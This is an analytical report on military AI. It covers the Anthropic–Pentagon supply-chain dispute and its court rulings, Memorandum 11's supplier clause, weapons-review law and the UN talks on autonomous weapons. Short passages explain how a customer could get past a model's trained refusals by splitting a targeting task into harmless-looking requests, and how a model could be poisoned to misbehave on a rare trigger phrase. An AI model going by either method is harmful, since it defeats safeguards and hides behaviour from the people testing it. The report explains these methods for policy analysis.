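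That description is fair, but it fits every large language model. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, so its only remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of the company.

| Measure | Latest ruling |
| --- | --- |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Unlawful retaliation (California, August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
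| Designation under section 3252 | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under section 4713 | Lawful (Washington, September) |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

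Until then, the position is probably much as MeriTalk described it after the first round of rulings in April. Anthropic cannot win Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other agencies may still buy it. The 180 days for removing Claude would have ended around 1 September. It is unclear how much of it the Pentagon had removed by then, particularly from the Maven Smart System, which used Claude during the Iran campaign.

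### How a supplier can limit use

A supplier can forbid uses in a contract, train a model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts. If it hosts the model on its own servers, it can also suspend the customer or switch to a new version overnight.

An incident in 2025 shows the difference between a commercial model and a government one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work. The Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov, and the California court found most of the technical facts about it undisputed:

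| Method | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | Anthropic can look for violations | The terms still bind, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still part of the model, though adapted to government work |
| Monitoring | Can sometimes block harmful activity | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and blocks nothing |
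| Hosting | Anthropic can cut off access | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model | Anthropic can offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it |

Once the model runs on a classified network, only its trained refusals still have a direct effect, and a determined customer could get around many of them. A program could prompt the model to list the vehicles in a report, then rank them by distance, then put the first one into a standard message format. Each request looks harmless, and the model receives no indication that other software will send the message to an armed drone.

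These facts undermined the Pentagon's original case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude.

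Poisoning is technically possible. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when it reads a rare phrase, and the model could pass ordinary testing because testers would be unlikely to try that phrase. But any supplier could do this, including one that had accepted every contract term, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to. The Pentagon could also have kept the version it had already tested.

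### The supplier clause in Memorandum 11

In June 2026 Trump's Memorandum 11 on AI in national security set a general policy on suppliers' power over deployed systems. The White House text requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. The clause also covers material changes made without the government's knowledge and approval.

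The test depends on what a supplier could do, whatever its intentions. A company that runs a model only on its own servers would fail because it could always turn the servers off, while one that hands over a fixed copy of the model would mostly pass.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the government may approve. The phrase about knowledge and approval comes directly after "materially modify", so it may apply only to changes. If so, a supplier could never keep an off switch, even if the agency wanted it to have one in case the model malfunctioned. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) instead treats approval as relevant to all the listed actions. A contract could avoid the problem by giving the agency the switch and requiring the supplier to report faults immediately.

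Read literally, the clause would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the company already could not shut down or alter its deployed models. It had a contractual right to object, which is different from a technical capability. Trained refusals are a harder case, since a model trained to refuse a request in a sense prevents its own use.

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for default, which assigns fault to the supplier, or for convenience, which does not. Where a relationship is necessary for national security, an agency head can grant an exception of up to a year and must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum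 does not specify whether the agency can renew the exception.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, presents this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Officials would probably like suppliers to read it that way. But the policies do not include the phrase "any lawful use", and one refusal during negotiations is hardly a repeated pattern. They also forbid unlawful surveillance, so in principle a company that helped an agency spy illegally should lose its contracts too.

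### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". The news site The Information published the memo, and the government later cited it in court. The memo is a rival's angry opinion and weak evidence about the contract.

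Fudan University reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, to deploy AI across its classified networks. Hegseth's January order implies that these contracts permit any lawful use, and it would apply equally to a new contract with Google. But the order sets only a common minimum, and the announcement does not show whether OpenAI or xAI negotiated further conditions, or what Google has accepted. Ranking the three by how strict their terms are would therefore be premature.

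The exact wording would matter. If the Pentagon wanted to put a language model in a drone that finds and attacks trucks by itself, a contract for any lawful use would allow this once the Pentagon had cleared the weapon under Directive 3000.09. A promise to follow Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons would allow the same drone, although it sounds stricter, and it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed the policy. A separate ban like Anthropic's would still apply whatever the directive said.

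### The case for leaving limits to the government

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the board of an AI company. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses.

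"Lethal autonomous warfare" has no agreed boundary. If a drone swarm hunts scattered tanks one by one, for example, the Pentagon's lawyers might call it semi-autonomous while the company's lawyers call the attack a breach of contract. Michael also says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for any exception to its limits. Such a call would make no sense if missiles were a minute away.

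The claim that Anthropic wanted a role in operations has less support in the record. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought a role beyond its usage limits, and the phone call concerned an offer to make exceptions to those limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. But Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it, and nobody had tried to stop it.

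The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in rejecting a supplier's terms and buying elsewhere. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the argument does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for its civilian payroll. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the Pentagon used supply chain law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Government lawyers replied that an ordinary wind-down might leave Claude inside other contractors' products. That worry is reasonable, but Michael's memo does not mention it, and ordinary procurement rules can also exclude subcontractors.

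### The case for a supplier's veto over its own product

"Any lawful use" is a much weaker limit when the customer writes many of the rules. The Pentagon can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress had not written the directive's safeguards into law by early December. EPIC points out that Memorandum 11 replaced an earlier framework that prohibited some uses outright. A supplier's terms are therefore one of the few limits that the armed forces cannot change on their own.

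A supplier also knows things about its model that the customer may not. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Limits set for that reason should be loosened when tests show that the model can handle more. But the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that no test result could resolve. A contract could treat the two reasons separately, setting agreed tests for reliability and openly stating what the company refuses on principle.

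A supplier's terms are a weak check on the military, though. The company can relax them whenever it needs the revenue, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon. A competitor can offer the same service without them. On a classified network, the supplier cannot tell whether the customer is complying. Giving the supplier the power to monitor use and intervene would make the limits effective, but it would also justify the Pentagon's fear that a company could interfere in a battle.

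The two limits also did not apply to most arsenal management. They allowed Claude to help staff find points of interest for a target list, as long as people chose the targets and approved the strikes. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented the strike on the school at Minab, where a person presumably approved a target with an outdated label.

The more useful effect of Anthropic's refusal may have been publicity, since it put the Pentagon's contract policy into newspapers and court records, where legislators could examine it. Severe penalties for refusing could keep such matters out of public view. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A supplier that fears a blacklist may keep quiet about a weakness in its model, and soldiers would then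 discover it in use.

### Replacing any one supplier

Wei and Shu use the dispute to argue for "decision sovereignty", which they define as a state's ability to keep control of six things even when it buys its models from companies:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles a task
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do or passes to a more senior person
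- the records needed for an audit
- the final approval of an action

In one proposed design, commercial models produce analysis in a common format. State-owned software then checks the analysis against the state's rules, records it and passes it to a person. No model's output can trigger an attack directly. Under the same proposal, buyers would test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

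By that test, the Pentagon was in a weak position in February. It gave itself six months to replace Claude and went to war with Iran the day after announcing its break with Anthropic. Memorandum 11 has since required agencies to speed up the process of bringing in models from several vendors.

A common format makes it easy to connect a new model, but the new model may give different advice. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 made opposite choices in Touchent's English-language nuclear test. An officer whose department swapped one for the other might see very different recommendations on the same screen. To be usable as a reserve, a model would need its own tests and some regular use by staff, which costs money every year.

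Two suppliers are also less of a safeguard if the same event can make both unavailable. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at the cloud company that hosts both models, the chance rises to a little over 5 per cent.

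A supplier's terms are a weaker check on a ministry that can replace the supplier, because the ministry can ignore objections from a company it no longer needs. The ministry also has much less reason to coerce the supplier. With a tested substitute ready, Hegseth could have let Anthropic's contract lapse without threatening to compel the company or blacklist it. However, this arrangement leaves the state free to loosen its own rules, so any outside limit would have to come from legislators and courts.

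For American allies, the US government can be as much of a risk as the supplier. Fudan University cites reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models for everywhere outside the United States, and that the company then disabled access to them worldwide. A European army with contracts for two American models could lose access to both because of a single US government order.

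## The law of war and the UN negotiations

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack in an armed conflict, whether or not software helped to choose the target. No treaty deals specifically with military AI, so commanders and courts must apply general rules, most of which governments wrote down in 1977. Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

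The 1977 rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined it. They still have to follow its core rules on attacks, because these are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Suppose targeting software labels a building a rocket store, with 90 per cent confidence, and estimates that a strike would kill two civilians nearby. A commander accepts the recommendation, but the building turns out to be a food warehouse with 30 civilians inside.

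The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The food warehouse was not a military objective. But the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so the mistake alone does not prove that this commander broke the rule.

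If attackers are in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school, Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it is not a military objective. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. Neither text specifies how much doubt is enough, so lawyers could argue about whether a 10 per cent chance of error triggers the presumption. If an AI system labels the building a military objective with 90 per cent confidence, but the screen shows only the label, the commander may not feel any doubt.

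The duty to take precautions is more demanding. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if they discover a mistake. What is feasible depends on the time available, and attackers usually have much more time to check a building than a mobile launcher. If commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, as press reports allege, there is a strong argument that they did not do everything feasible.

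Better software may also raise the standard expected of commanders. Once a program can compare a target list with public maps in seconds, the comparison is clearly feasible, and a commander who skips it has a weaker excuse than one without the tool.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander in the example saw an estimate of two deaths, which assumed that the label was right. With a 10 per cent chance that 30 more civilians are inside, the expected number of deaths is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5. Lawyers usually treat doubt about what a building is as a matter of distinction, so the extra three deaths may not appear in any proportionality assessment. The law has no formula for "excessive", so even when software estimates the deaths, a person still has to decide how many would be too many.

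### Who is responsible for the mistake

The commander in the example has probably not committed a war crime, because an honest mistake about the facts usually rules out the necessary intent. Repeated mistakes could amount to recklessness, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though the statute of the International Criminal Court seems to require more. A commander who approves hundreds of names knowing that about one in ten is wrong, as the allegations about Lavender would imply, is in a much worse legal position than one who trusted a single wrong label.

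Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine doesn't fit faulty software well, because a program cannot commit a crime, and if the analyst who passed on its recommendation acted honestly, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. It is more useful when staff knowingly approve targets without examining them and their commander tolerates this.

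A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and nobody has to prove that any particular person meant harm. It cannot avoid responsibility for a strike by blaming a contractor's software, because its own officer ordered the strike. The state owes compensation if the strike was unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on a reasonable mistake is unlawful.

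A very similar error occurred without AI in 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake did not contain the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew were not to blame, because they had been given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had misinformed them. The United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer, and nobody was prosecuted.

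An outside court is unlikely to settle who was responsible for the Minab strike, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state has to consider the use it expects, but not every possible misuse. It can design its own review procedure, and it does not have to publish the result or let anyone check it. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular process. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

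The Protocol does not define "means" or "method". Lawyers usually take means to be weapons and the equipment for using them, and methods to be ways of fighting. A computer that aims a gun is part of the weapon. Maven is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, it is an intelligence tool, like a map, and does not need a review. On a broader reading, choosing targets from a list that software has ranked is a method of warfare, and a state should review it even if every missile it uses has already passed review.

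The broader reading is more convincing for software that proposes targets. With a program like Lavender, whether the intended use is lawful depends much more on how the program identifies fighters than on the type of bomb. Before anyone used Lavender's list, reviewers could have asked about the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second check that Israeli officers later described. Article 36 does not stop a state from adopting this reading on its own, without a new treaty.

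Neither reading easily covers stock allocation. If a distribution plan has left an officer with only heavy missiles for a target beside an apartment block, the duty to choose the less harmful weapon covers only feasible choices, and a lighter missile in another region is not feasible. The officer must still hold fire if the harm would be excessive. The Protocol also contains a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which might cover some planning, but it would be very hard to show that a planner who moved missiles months earlier had breached it.

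### Updates after approval

Legal reviews of weapons work better for an artillery shell, which may stay the same for decades, than for software. If a supplier updates a model every two weeks and a review takes eight weeks, the version the lawyers approve will already be four updates old. An approval that doesn't cover later updates is soon of little use, but few ministries could repeat the whole review every two weeks.

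One compromise is to review changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Negotiators in Geneva included this in a 2025 draft on autonomous weapons. Someone then has to judge which changes are significant, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its impact. Changing one line of code may be enough to make software flag a building at 80 per cent confidence instead of 90, but this could double the length of a target list.

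Reviewers would probably do better to approve a set of limits. They could specify a standard test, a maximum error rate for each type of target and the places where the army may use the system. Only an update that exceeded these limits would go back to the lawyers. This would not catch errors in the data, so Maven could have passed a sound review and still displayed the outdated label at Minab.

### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

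The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular types of weapon through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to draft the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

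The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as it stood that December, defines such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target in advance. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it:

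- commanders should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that they can anticipate and control the effects
- the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, including by learning during use
- people should be able to deactivate the system in time, or it should be able to disable itself

Other parts of the draft cover testing, training and measures against automation bias. "Context-appropriate" is nearly as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the list makes it easier to show that a state has fallen short.

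The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its definition has an exception for attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific targets and the timing. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that day that he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. In his view, a "specific group of targets" has to be one that people have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a general class from which the system picks.

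The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies a weapon by how the military intends to use it. Under the Geneva definition, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself would have the relevant capability even if its operators always chose its targets. Attacks on targets the operators chose would seem to fall under the exception, however.

### Deletions on the last day

American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the final day, the Washington Post reported. According to Tan's summary of that report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the deleted passages would have required systems to work predictably and reliably, users to take ethics into account, and people to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The changes were made in a closed meeting. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller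 delegations struggled to keep up.

The Post also noticed that some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States is unlikely to have thought them unworkable. It may have wanted to avoid a text that other governments could hold it to, particularly while it was rewriting the directive.

The report kept enough for Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) to call it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The adopted text still requires responsible human command and appropriate limits on targets, duration and area. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

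States agree on the wording but disagree about its effect. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards. Turkey, which is not bound by Article 36, added that it would carry out legal reviews only as far as its own obligations require.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition is reasonably clear for drones and missiles, but most of the software involved in managing an arsenal falls outside it.

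| System | Covered? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that hunts for tanks by itself | Yes | It picks its own targets from a class |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Probably | It can select and engage missiles by itself |
| Missile homing in on a truck that an officer chose | No | A person chose the target and the timing |
| Maven, with people approving each strike | Apparently not | A person formally chooses each target |
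| Ammunition forecaster or distribution planner | No | It is not combined with a weapon |

The exception for targets that people choose seems to apply no matter how carefully they choose them. An officer who approved a proposed target after nine seconds would apparently satisfy it as well as one who had studied the building for an hour. The deleted passage on reviewing AI-identified targets came closest to addressing this problem, although it was part of a text on autonomous weapons.

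A narrow definition has practical advantages, since the CCW exists to regulate weapons and governments are unlikely to agree on rules for databases when they cannot agree on any for drones. But a treaty based on this definition would give armies a reason to keep a nominal human approval step in a fast targeting process, because that step would exempt the whole process from the treaty.

### The November review conference

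Support for a treaty had grown by the time the CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states that regarded the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a different count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which found 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

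Seven states led the push: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States wanted a voluntary document, and Russia saw no need for new restrictions. Britain and China took less definite positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Both welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, without saying whether the result should be a treaty. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares the proposals with the decision:

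| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

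Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the compromise proposal failed. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night, "protocol" became "instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

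The experts will meet in March and August 2027 and report to the parties in 2028, recommending whether their text should become a binding protocol. This is a small step forward, because the experts must now write the instrument itself, whereas their previous task was only to list its elements. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". But the experts work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

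### Resolutions in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, and no state has a veto. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how isolated the opponents of a treaty are. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with American support. The 2025 version called on the CCW's parties to finish the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and 156 states voted for it in committee. The 2026 version called on the parties to move to negotiations. It passed in committee on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

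A separate series of resolutions, started by the Netherlands and South Korea in 2024, covers military AI in general. These resolutions are more relevant to arsenals because they are not limited to weapons and affirm that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. The first passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, but the United States opposed its successor in 2025. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the 2026 UN discussions of military AI as a new forum for international norms. The General Assembly deals with nuclear command and control in a separate resolution.

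### The political declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training against automation bias, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its definition of military AI explicitly includes decision-support software and even payroll and accounting programs, so it covers software that forecasts ammunition needs. The declaration is a political commitment with no provision for reporting or inspection.

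The Netherlands launched a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. These also cover the whole range of military uses, and their documents are also voluntary. Support from the largest military powers has declined:

| Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political declaration, 2023 | 58 | Yes | No |
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
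| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña document, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia has endorsed none of the four. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea were among those that signed in A Coruña.

The instruments with the broadest scope are therefore the weakest. A government that signed the declaration and then used untested software to run its depots would be breaking a promise without violating any law, and outsiders would probably never find out.

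### The Red Cross's case for new limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why existing rules are not enough.

Soldiers are legally protected from attack as soon as they are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC's best argument is that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon would reliably detect this change. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

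The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus becomes one through its use, and a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters when a drone finds it in the afternoon. This limit would barely affect air defence against missiles, but it would rule out some lawful attacks, such as those on civilian lorries that an enemy has converted to carry rockets. It would not have helped at Minab, where people apparently approved the target.

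### The case for a treaty

States that want a treaty share many of these concerns, but they also stress the need for common rules. Austria told the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript. The objection is a good one because, under general duties alone, one army may decide that human judgement means approving each target, and another that it means switching on a drone in the morning. Both can claim to be following the law, and neither can easily show that the other is wrong.

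The CCW's parties set a precedent in 1995 by adopting a protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies already find them useful and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, because the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The United States argued before the conference that states can apply a voluntary document at once and revise it as technology changes, whereas a treaty must first be ratified. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians.

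The most persuasive argument against a new treaty is that most of what people fear is already illegal. An army that does not verify its targets is breaking a rule that has existed for decades, and it might ignore a new treaty too. More training, better records and honest investigations could save more lives than another treaty.

However, existing law is a much weaker argument against detailed rules. If the duty to verify a target already implies some minimum of human review, writing that minimum down should add very little burden for a law-abiding state. Leaving it unwritten lets each government judge its own compliance, usually in secret.

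### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. States could adopt such a treaty by majority vote, and it might influence states that don't join by making a weapon disreputable or harder to sell.

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that one without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The mine ban treaty supports this worry. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

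Negotiators outside the CCW would be free to cover more than weapons. They could, for instance, require a legal review of any software that nominates targets, and a record of who checked each target. So far the main treaty proposals cover only autonomous weapons, as do the two paragraphs that the ICRC wanted to add to the experts' text in August.
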